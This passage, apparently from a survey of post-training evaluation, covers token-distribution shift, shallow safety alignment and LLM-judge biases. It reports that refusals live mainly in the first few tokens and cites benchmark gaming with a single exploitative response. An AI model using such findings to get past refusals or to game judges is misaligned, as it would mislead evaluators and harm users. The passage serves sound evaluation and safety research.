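Lin and colleagues ran the analysis on the 1,000 instructions they had collected for testing URIAL. With Llama-2-7B and its tuned version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three, which leaves 14.5% marginal and 7.8% shifted. They compared three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models: Llama 2 with Llama-2-chat, Llama 2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Llama-2-chat's tuning included reinforcement learning, while Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had received only SFT. They report a shifted share of 5–7% across these pairs, slightly below the 7.8% that their other figures imply for Llama 2. *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), the web page that accompanies the paper, gives 5–8%.

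In one example, the query is which dog breed is the smallest. The answer, "Chihuahua", is at an unshifted position, as are most of the words about the dog's weight and length. The base model can write a fluent answer if the text already begins "Thank you for asking! The".

The tokens that shifted most often included "Thank", "Hello" and "Great". They also included words that introduce lists, such as "Here", and the numeral 1 at the start of a list. Others, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", belonged to refusals and warnings. "Remember" often shifted near the end of an answer, where it introduced a closing reminder.

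The shift also shrank later in the answer. The average KL divergence fell, and the probability the base model gave to the tuned model's token rose close to 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, that token's average rank in the base model's predictions was below 5. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an AI assistant and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

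The shares support this conclusion better than the word lists do. A stylistic word such as "However" can shift in hundreds of answers, but a corrected name or number may shift only once. A list of the most frequently shifted tokens will therefore consist mostly of stylistic words even if tuning also changed many facts. A better test would be to label every shifted position in a random sample of answers as style or content.

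### The base model reads the tuned model's answer

If 77.7% of positions are unshifted, the base model's greedy choice differs from the tuned model's token at the other 22.3%. If those positions were spread evenly and independently through the text, a base model writing the answer on its own would first choose a different token at about the fourth or fifth position on average. It would probably do so sooner, since shifts are more common near the start. After that, it would be continuing its own text, whereas the procedure always has it continue the tuned model's text. The 77.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the answer the base model would have written on its own.

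The tuned model's answer also works as a prompt for the base model. By the hundredth token, the base model has read 99 tokens of a good reply in the right format, and continuing such a reply is much easier than starting one. This probably explains some of the decline in disagreement between the two models over the course of the answer. Longer context also makes text easier to predict in general, so two models with no shared training might agree more toward the end of an answer too.

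Many tokens are easy to predict with or without tuning. Almost any competent model will predict "of" after "instead" in most sentences, or the second half of a long name. An unrelated base model of similar quality could provide a baseline by ranking the same tokens. If it ranks 70% of them first, then most of the 77.7% reflects how predictable the text is, and the remaining 7.7 points are closer to what the two Llama models have in common. Having the tuned model rank tokens in text written by the base model would show where tuning leads to different choices from those the base model makes on its own.

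### Refusals and the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) measured the shift on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. A third model, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with its safeguards removed, wrote the answers. The researchers computed the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at every position of these answers. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, a family of open models from Google, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

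Since the text is fixed, this result doesn't depend on the base model being given a good answer. It means that tuning made these models much less likely to start a harmful answer, but changed their predictions much less after such an answer had begun. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and trace it to the training data and rewards. People who write SFT examples have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

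The researchers also tested how a refusal opening affects the harmfulness of a model's replies without any tuning. They started each base model's reply with a few fixed words, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Words that open the reply | Llama-2-7B base: harmful replies | Gemma-7B base: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
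| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Llama-2-7B-chat opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of these instructions. Pretraining text contains many passages that start with a refusal and continue refusing, so tuning can make a model look safe by changing little besides the opening of its responses.

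These results are good evidence of how easily a developer can get refusals, but they also show why the share of shifted positions is a poor measure of how important a change is. In a 200-token reply, the words "I cannot" are about 1% of the text. If tuning changed only those two words, a report that 99% of positions were unshifted would be accurate but would omit the only change that mattered to the user.

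The tendency of tuning to shift only the first few tokens is also partly a result of common tuning methods, not a fixed property of base models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents its training examples in stages. It measures how strongly tuning suppresses each token of an unsafe response, up to position 128, averaged over 200 responses. Across three models, the staged version produced about three times as much total suppression. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary safety tuning has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with ordinary DPO.

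### Separating style from calculation

The word lists suggest that most changes are stylistic, but they can't show what stylistic changes achieve on their own. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* describes an experiment that tries to isolate them. A language model processes its input through many layers, which end in a list of numbers h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for every possible next token. The researchers kept all of the base model's earlier layers fixed and trained only an adjustment ΔW to the final matrix. Its scores became

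(W + ΔW) h,

and training minimised the KL divergence from the tuned model's predictions. The modified model can learn to choose different words given what the base model has already computed, but it can't change those earlier computations. The researchers call what it learns superficial knowledge.

| Llama 2 model | Maths problems solved | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Answers both true and informative |
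|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base with new final layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B tuned | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base with new final layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B tuned | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new final layer eliminated harmful replies, as tuning did. On average, it also reproduced 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. By contrast, tuning the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 66% to 84%, probably because few of those examples contain refusals.

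The results by token position fit those of Qi and colleagues. Over 100 test samples, the base and tuned models differed most in about the first ten tokens. The new final layer almost eliminated the difference there, but a gap remained later in the answer.

One maths problem shows what can cause such a gap. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55, and the model must find the total. The base model adds the three prices and ignores the quantities. With the new final layer, it starts with "To find the total cost" and correctly works out $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The tuned model gives the correct total, $694. In its answer, 15 tokens differ from the base model's top prediction. Most are words such as "To" and "There", but one is the 6 in 694, where the base model would have written an 8.

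That 6 is only one shifted token in fifteen, but it determines whether the answer is right. The opening words "To find" also matter because they lead the model to work in steps, which produced three correct subtotals that the base model never attempted. Tokens classed as stylistic can therefore still affect the content.

The experiment separates superficial from deep knowledge by where a change is in the network, which is a clear but somewhat arbitrary criterion. Llama-2-7B's final matrix has about 131 million weights, so an adjustment to it can hold a lot of information. This is why the method did badly when Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted bits.

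### Reinforcement learning changes few tokens

Lin and colleagues studied chat models from 2023. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba applied a similar analysis to models tuned by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which they compared with two tuned versions on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. One version was tuned with SimpleRL, which uses GRPO and keeps the tuned model close to the base model. The other was tuned with DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the base model and allows larger changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

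The team used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model's predictions with the average of the two:

JS = ½ D_KL(P_base ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(P_tuned ‖ M), with M = ½ (P_base + P_tuned).

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives the same value whichever model comes first. It cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability, which happens when researchers keep only the most probable tokens.

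On the tuned models' own answers, the divergence was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. It was highest at the beginning of the response, lower in the middle, and slightly higher again at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. A version of the same base model tuned by SFT differed at many more positions, throughout the response.

The team then tested whether those few positions mattered. In one experiment, the base model generated the solution, but the tuned model supplied the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the tuned model generated the solution and the base model supplied the tokens at those positions. The counts exclude swaps that did not change the token.

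| Tuned version | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | AIME 2024 accuracy before | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Tuned model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Tuned model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing 4–10% of the tokens was enough to transfer nearly the whole gain or to remove it. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so the gain did not depend on a single decisive token. The base model's replacements mostly looked reasonable to a human reader but still led to wrong solutions.

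This is the clearest evidence that the share of changed positions is a poor measure of how much tuning achieved. Finding the places to intervene required running the tuned model at every position, and the tuned model also supplied the replacement tokens, so the result doesn't show that the base model was only 38 tokens away from being able to solve these problems.

Lin and colleagues' rank categories would have missed much of the change, because they would label most of the influential positions, where JS divergence exceeded 0.1, as unshifted or marginal. At these positions, the tuned model's most likely token was also the base model's most likely token about 30% of the time. It was in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. A threshold of 0.1 can miss changes too. The earlier example, with 0.90 and 0.10 against 0.51 and 0.49, has a JS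 divergence of 0.098.

The ranks support the superficial alignment hypothesis, since reinforcement learning mostly chose among tokens to which the base model already gave high probability. But choosing better among them raised accuracy on a hard mathematics test from 8% to 44%. That change is superficial in terms of what the base model could write, but probably not to someone who cares about what it does write.

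### The range of possible answers

Greedy decoding gives one answer per query, so the rank analysis can't show whether tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives. To study this, Lake and colleagues drew five answers to each question from Llama-2-7B and five from its tuned version. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of word stems they share divided by the number of distinct stems across both, so a value of 1 means that the answers use exactly the same stems.

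Tuning made the model's answers more similar to one another. On 434 questions with conflicting evidence or opinions, the average similarity was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the tuned one. On 50 open-ended questions from LIMA, it rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Prompting the base model with URIAL also raised similarity, but by less, to 0.23 and 0.24 respectively.

Lake and colleagues argue that tuning removes little useful information. They asked GPT-4 how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content the tuned model's answer covered. Base answers with content missing from the tuned answers tended to be unhelpful. The tuned answers were also longer, about eleven times as long on the contested questions, and often combined points that appeared only in separate samples from the base model. When GPT-4 sorted the answers by position, most base answers were arguments for "yes"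 or "no", while the tuned answers much more often covered both sides.

The paper describes this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. This shift explains much of the lost variety, at least for questions that have several defensible answers. The contested questions can be answered with a yes or no and some discussion, so the results don't show what happens to fiction or jokes, where users may want the samples themselves to differ. Longer answers on the same topic also tend to share more words, but length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions were less than a quarter as long as the tuned Llama's and even more alike, at 0.45.

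Lake and colleagues use the same measure as evidence that base models can reproduce tuned answers when the prompt contains examples and hints. On the LIMA questions, the similarity of 0.33 between base and tuned answers comes from the best match among five base-model samples, while the 0.34 between one tuned answer and another is an average over pairs. The result therefore shows that a handful of samples includes a good imitation, but not that a typical sample is one.

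### What a small shift can mean

A small shift in token distributions may mean that the base model already behaved much like an assistant, or that the tuning was too weak to change much.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found that the tuning method greatly affects how much next-token predictions shift. They tuned the same base models on the same instruction datasets, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA adapters, and then repeated Lin and colleagues' analysis. The adapters shifted predictions only slightly, even when the dataset grew to 326,000 examples, while updating all the weights shifted them much more. Within each sentence, the adapters changed mostly the first 5% of tokens, whereas the changes from full tuning were spread more evenly.

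The base model is the same in these comparisons, so the difference must come from tuning. Ghosh and colleagues used one learning rate for both methods, and LoRA usually needs a higher rate, so some of LoRA's small shift may be due to undertrained adapters. The adapter-tuned models still gave the more factual answers. The fully tuned models more often borrowed wrong details from training examples on similar subjects. A larger shift can therefore indicate damage rather than better alignment.

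The score after tuning helps to interpret a difference in how far predictions shift. Suppose two arms go through identical tuning, and arm B shifts half as much as arm A. If both then follow instructions equally well, arm B needed less change. If arm B still answers badly, the tuning may have had little effect. The comparison should measure the shift on each arm's own answers and on a fixed set of answers shared by both arms, because a difference on their own answers could come from one arm generating more predictable text.

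Even when the scores are equal, a third possible explanation is that arm B's pretraining data contained assistant-style text. Its base model may already give "Here are some" a high probability after a request, so tuning raises that probability less. As with small fine-tuning sets, only a controlled pretraining ablation can separate the effect of assistant-style text from that of ordinary text.

### Changes in how the model predicts the user

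Token-distribution shift, like the SFT loss, is usually computed only on the assistant's response. If tuning just teaches the model to act as an assistant during the assistant's turns, its predictions of the user's text should stay about the same.

In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) tested this with a method that Marks and colleagues had tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an unfinished message, a user says that a coin flip will decide whether the model gets a harmless or a harmful task. The message stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Nothing in the text makes heads more likely than tails, so a neutral predictor should give the harmless task a probability of about one half.

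Pairing each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful tasks gives 100 pairs. Each pair appears in four versions, which vary the order of the tasks and which side of the coin goes with which task, so a general bias toward the word "heads" cancels out. The measure is the probability of the outcome that leads to the harmless task minus the probability of the other outcome, averaged over all 400 items.

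Base models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families had a bias near zero, though the largest Qwen model was a mild exception. Most of the tuned models leaned toward the harmless task, and larger models generally leaned further. The bias was +0.078 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, +0.577 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and +0.662 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, which gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%. One small Gemma model leaned slightly the other way, which Nguyen could not explain.

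The bias seems connected to the assistant's own preferences. Nguyen separately asked six of the tuned models which task in each pair they would rather do. The more strongly a model rejected a harmful task, the larger the bias in its coin-flip predictions tended to be, with a pooled correlation of 0.62. Adapters that other researchers had trained to give bad advice about finance or extreme sports reversed the bias in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, even though their training covered only the assistant's replies and the user requests were harmless.

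The intermediate checkpoints of OLMo models show when the bias appears. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version of OLMo 3.1, it was absent after SFT and rose sharply after DPO. The Think version of OLMo 3 went through the same types of training but never developed it. The preference data for Instruct compared chat responses, while the data for Think compared the outputs of stronger and weaker reasoning models. Nguyen infers that the bias comes from preferences about how an assistant should behave, not from DPO itself. This is plausible, but the two training pipelines also differ in other ways.

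These prompts are artificial, and Nguyen did not test whether the bias also appears when the coin flip and tasks concern other people. The effect could therefore be a general expectation that stories turn out well. Either way, tuning changed predictions at positions that the usual analysis leaves out, so a small shift in the assistant's replies doesn't show that tuning left the rest of the model unchanged.

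The coin-flip test is convenient for comparing two arms because every model is given the same text and the test works on base models. A bias before any tuning would suggest that an arm had learned some of the assistant's preferences during pretraining. The mild bias in the largest Qwen base model could have come from assistant-style data in its corpus, but checking this would require a matched model trained without such data.

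## Win rates decided by a judge model

Token-distribution shift doesn't measure how good a tuned model's answers are. Paying people to rate answers is slow and expensive, so most studies of assistant behaviour have a strong language model rate them instead. Nearly all the chat scores in the sections on prompting and fine-tuning came from such judges, so any weakness in the judges affects those scores.

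### What the judge reads and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two main methods. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer, writes a short explanation and gives a grade from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. The researchers instruct the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. For pairs, they also instruct it to ignore the order and length of the answers.

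Their 80 MT-Bench questions are split evenly across eight categories. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence starting with the letter A. The usual score is the average single-answer grade over both turns of all the questions. GPT-4 graded maths poorly, even on problems it could solve. In 20 trials with the ordinary pairwise prompt, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times. That fell to six when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to three when the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then added its solution to the judging prompt.

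AlpacaEval uses pairs. For each of 805 instructions, the tested model and a fixed reference model both write an answer. A program puts the two in random order, and the judge returns the probability fᵢ that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is

100 × (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ, with i running over the n prompts,

so a model compared with itself gets 50%. The first version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both reference and judge.

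Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 requests that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo scored each request on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers sampled 500 from the high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own solution first, then rates its preference between the tested answer and the reference on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the answers swapped. A Bradley–Terry model converts the judgments into a strength β for each model, where

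P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions | 805 instructions | 500 difficult requests |
| Original judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Answer to beat | None | GPT-4 Turbo's | GPT-4's (March 2023 version) |
| Order of answers | Not applicable | Random | Both orders |
| Score | Average grade out of 10 | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate from the fitted strengths |

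### Agreement with human raters

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 and a human rater picked the same winner 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human raters. These figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. When ties are included and the changed verdicts are counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. Random guessing would give 33%.

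The *AlpacaEval* documentation reports a similar comparison on about 650 instructions with four human ratings each. The GPT-4 judge matched the majority of raters 69.2% of the time, and a single rater matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2%, so agreeing with people about as often as they agree with each other is a low standard on this kind of data.

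Agreement looks much better for whole leaderboards. With length control, AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's. But models on a leaderboard vary widely in quality, while two matched arms of a pretraining experiment may be nearly equal. Zheng and colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones, so agreement on two matched arms is probably near 70%. MT-Bench is especially weak at separating models. When Li and colleagues compared 20 well-known models, its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of the pairs, while Arena-Hard's separated 87.4%.

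Judges also agree more with voters than with answer keys. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench, a set of questions with known answers. LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with HELM, another benchmark with known answers.

More recent work questions both the judges and the human labels used to check them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests judges for 12 kinds of bias and finds that even strong ones, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are highly susceptible to several. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues against treating human labels as a gold standard, because annotators defer to apparent authority and overlook misinformation. If people and judges make the same mistakes, their agreement will overstate how accurate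 the judges are.

### What the judge would prefer at equal length

Both people and judges tend to favour long answers, and developers can exploit this. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They estimate this with a logistic regression on the judge's past preferences. For a tested model m, a reference model b and an instruction x, the predicted chance that m wins is

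logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ ],

where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term is the general difference in quality between the models. In the second, Δ is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation, and the tanh function makes extra length matter less and less. The third term allows for how hard the instruction is, with γₓ estimated from the whole leaderboard. Setting the second term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

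Suppose the first term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the third term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 ≈ 0.21, and the model wins 55% of the time. At equal length the sum is −0.4 and it wins 40%. (These numbers are invented.)

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 51.6%. With the correction, the correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that increase is modest (p = 0.07). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes one Llama model whose length-controlled win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

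The regression can also inflate a model's win rate by counting predicted wins for answers the model never wrote. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were already good and about as long as the reference. The regression attributed the losses to shortness, and the win rate went from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. Base models may cause the same problem in reverse. If an arm often loses because it fails to stop, the regression may attribute the losses to the extra length and predict too high a win rate.

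Length can also be part of what an experiment tests. If training on instruction data leads arm B to give fuller, more useful answers, length control removes some of that benefit, so a study should report the win rate with and without length control.

Li and colleagues extended the method to headings, bold text and lists. Asking a Llama model for more detail raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but with style control the detailed version scored slightly below the default (39.8 against 41.7). Asking for more markdown formatting raised the uncontrolled score by only 0.4 points but lowered the controlled score by 6.8 points. Style control seems to have overcorrected in that case, unless the extra formatting also made the answers worse.

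### How large a gap has to be

Even a perfect judge gives an uncertain win rate, because another set of prompts would give a different one. If each comparison is a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p on n prompts is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a win rate of 50% on 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. It would be 2.2 points with Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 5.6 points with 80 prompts. Judging each prompt in both orders doesn't double the sample size, because both judgments compare the same two answers.

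If two arms each have a win rate near 50% and the researcher treats their scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. The gap must be at least 1.96 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, so the arms would need to differ by about 5 points.

The two arms' scores aren't independent if both arms answer the same prompts. The reference may have an excellent answer to one prompt, so that both arms lose, and a poor answer to another, so that both win. Such prompts add noise to each arm's win rate but don't help measure the difference between the arms. A paired analysis removes this noise by computing the difference dᵢ between the arms' results on each prompt. The standard error of the gap is then the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. If the two arms' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls from 2.5 to 1.8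 points, and a gap of 3.5 points is statistically significant at the 5% level.

These calculations cover only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Pretraining the same arm again with another random seed could also change its score, and using more prompts wouldn't show by how much.

### Errors that more prompts don't remove

Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of answers similar in quality. They then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and an early Claude model for 23.8%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the answers were nearly equal, but answers from two matched arms may be nearly equal too. One remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win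 only if the same answer wins twice.

Giving GPT-4 three examples of good judgments raised its consistency to 77.5%, though Zheng and colleagues worried that examples could introduce new biases. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) confirms that examples can bias judges that accept or reject single answers. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points. Examples with an equal excess of rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make individual verdicts reliable.

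To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. An answer can also win without addressing the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same response to every question, with wording designed to exploit the judge, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

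Style is a harder problem because it can affect win rates even when no one cheats. Feuer and colleagues took the Arena-Hard answers of their best model, a tuned Llama-3-8B, and changed all of them in one respect at a time. They added factual errors by hand and had GPT-4o-mini do the other rewrites, with instructions to keep every factual claim. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge.

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
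|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

Few people would consider sarcasm seven times as bad as a serious factual error, though an answer with one wrong fact may still be mostly right, and some of the compressed answers may have lost useful explanation.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, correctness and three other qualities alongside their overall preference. Across models, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall preference, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations are weaker evidence than the rewrites, because when a judge gives all its ratings at once, its overall preference may influence its style rating.

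The bias can lead researchers who look only at the judge's score to overestimate how much training improved a model. Adding DPO to a Llama-3-8B model tuned on the Magpie dataset more than doubled its judge-assigned score on Arena-Hard, from 18.0 to 40.8, but its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Instruction following rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error, and safety improved by 5.0 points.

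### Imitating ChatGPT without matching it

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how much assistant style alone can raise a rating. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

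On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the same tuning lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA from 20% to 15%. Tuning it instead on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the test's format raised its accuracy to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

The style of the answers explains the high ratings. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, the untuned LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time. After tuning on 150 million tokens of conversation, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing GPT-4 with crowd workers wouldn't have fixed the problem.

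A learning curve scored by a judge can therefore flatten while other abilities are still improving. Zheng and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B on 3,000 selected conversations and, separately, on the full set, which had about 77 times as many tokens. With the full set, the MT-Bench score rose only from 5.95 to 6.00, while accuracy on MMLU, the test of school and professional subjects, rose from 37.3% to 47.1%. One reason for the small MT-Bench gain may be that the selected conversations were better than the full set's average.

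### Judges that are assistants themselves

If the judge model is an assistant and favors text that resembles its own, a model pretrained on assistant-style data may win because it has learned that style, even if its answers are no more helpful.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude gave their own answers win rates 10% and 25% higher, respectively, than people did, but the data were too limited to establish a bias. A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as the extra probability that a judge picks its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model of similar ability.

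Recent results depend heavily on such controls. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares raw average scores from ten judges. GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers, Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Other ways of measuring the bias on the same data gave different results. Self-preference is therefore probably real in some settings, but its size is uncertain.

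The judge is usually not one of the arms being compared, so its preference for similar models matters more than its preference for its own answers (self-preference). *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier findings that judges favour models that behave like them, and that self-preference is related to perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for the judge to predict. Pretraining on assistant-style data would probably make an arm's answers easier for an assistant to predict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that response style and the judge's post-training data both influence self-preference. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models tuned on their outputs.

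None of these studies compares matched pretraining arms, so the size of the effect in an ablation is unknown. Whether the effect is an error depends on the claim. A developer has good reason to reward structured, polite answers if users like them. But a researcher who claims that instruction data made the model better at understanding requests needs evidence that the model's higher win rate doesn't come from presentation alone.

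### When both arms lose almost every comparison

Base models often score so badly that a judge can't tell them apart. On MT-Bench, the untuned LLaMA-7B scored 2.74 and LLaMA-13B 2.61, although the larger model was 12 points more accurate on MMLU. A strong reference makes this worse. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model, won 26.5% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 in the first version of AlpacaEval and 2.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0, before length control. (The judge changed as well as the reference.)

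Suppose arm A performs like Alpaca-7B and arm B is somewhat better, by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Treating the arms' scores as independent gives:

| Reference | Arm A wins | Arm B wins | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6% | 4.2% | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 26.5% | 37.3% | 10.8 points | 2.3 points |

The difference in quality is the same in both rows, but it is clear only against the weaker reference. A researcher could choose a reference that both arms beat between 30% and 70% of the time in a pilot test. The researcher could also compare the arms directly, and arm B would then need to win about 53.5% of 805 comparisons for a significant lead. Feuer and colleagues point out that pairwise preferences need not be transitive, so arm B can beat arm A directly and still do worse than arm A against a third model. Reporting a direct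 comparison along with win rates against one or two fixed references would reveal this.

### Separating presentation from quality

Using several judges helps reduce biases that differ between them. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo alone to 0.97 and reduced the bias towards each judge's own family. For an ablation, at least one judge should come from a family whose outputs are in neither arm's training data. But a panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, and Feuer and colleagues found nearly the same weight on style in all four of their judges.

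With a rubric, the judge model checks each answer against specific requirements, such as whether a recipe includes oven temperature and cooking time, instead of deciding which answer is better. The researcher should then add up the separate results, because style can dominate again if the judge gives an overall verdict. Rubrics don't remove every bias. *Who Judges Matters* cites work that found that judges also favor models from their own family in rubric-based grading.

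Style-matched rewrites test the problem more directly. Another model rewrites the answers from both arms and the reference in the same plain style, without adding, removing or correcting claims. If arm B leads by 12 points before the rewrite and by 3 points afterwards, most of its lead came from presentation. The rewriting model may fix mistakes, so the researcher should also rewrite some answers to questions with an answer key and check that accuracy stays the same. The researcher should count failures to stop separately, because a rewrite would remove them.

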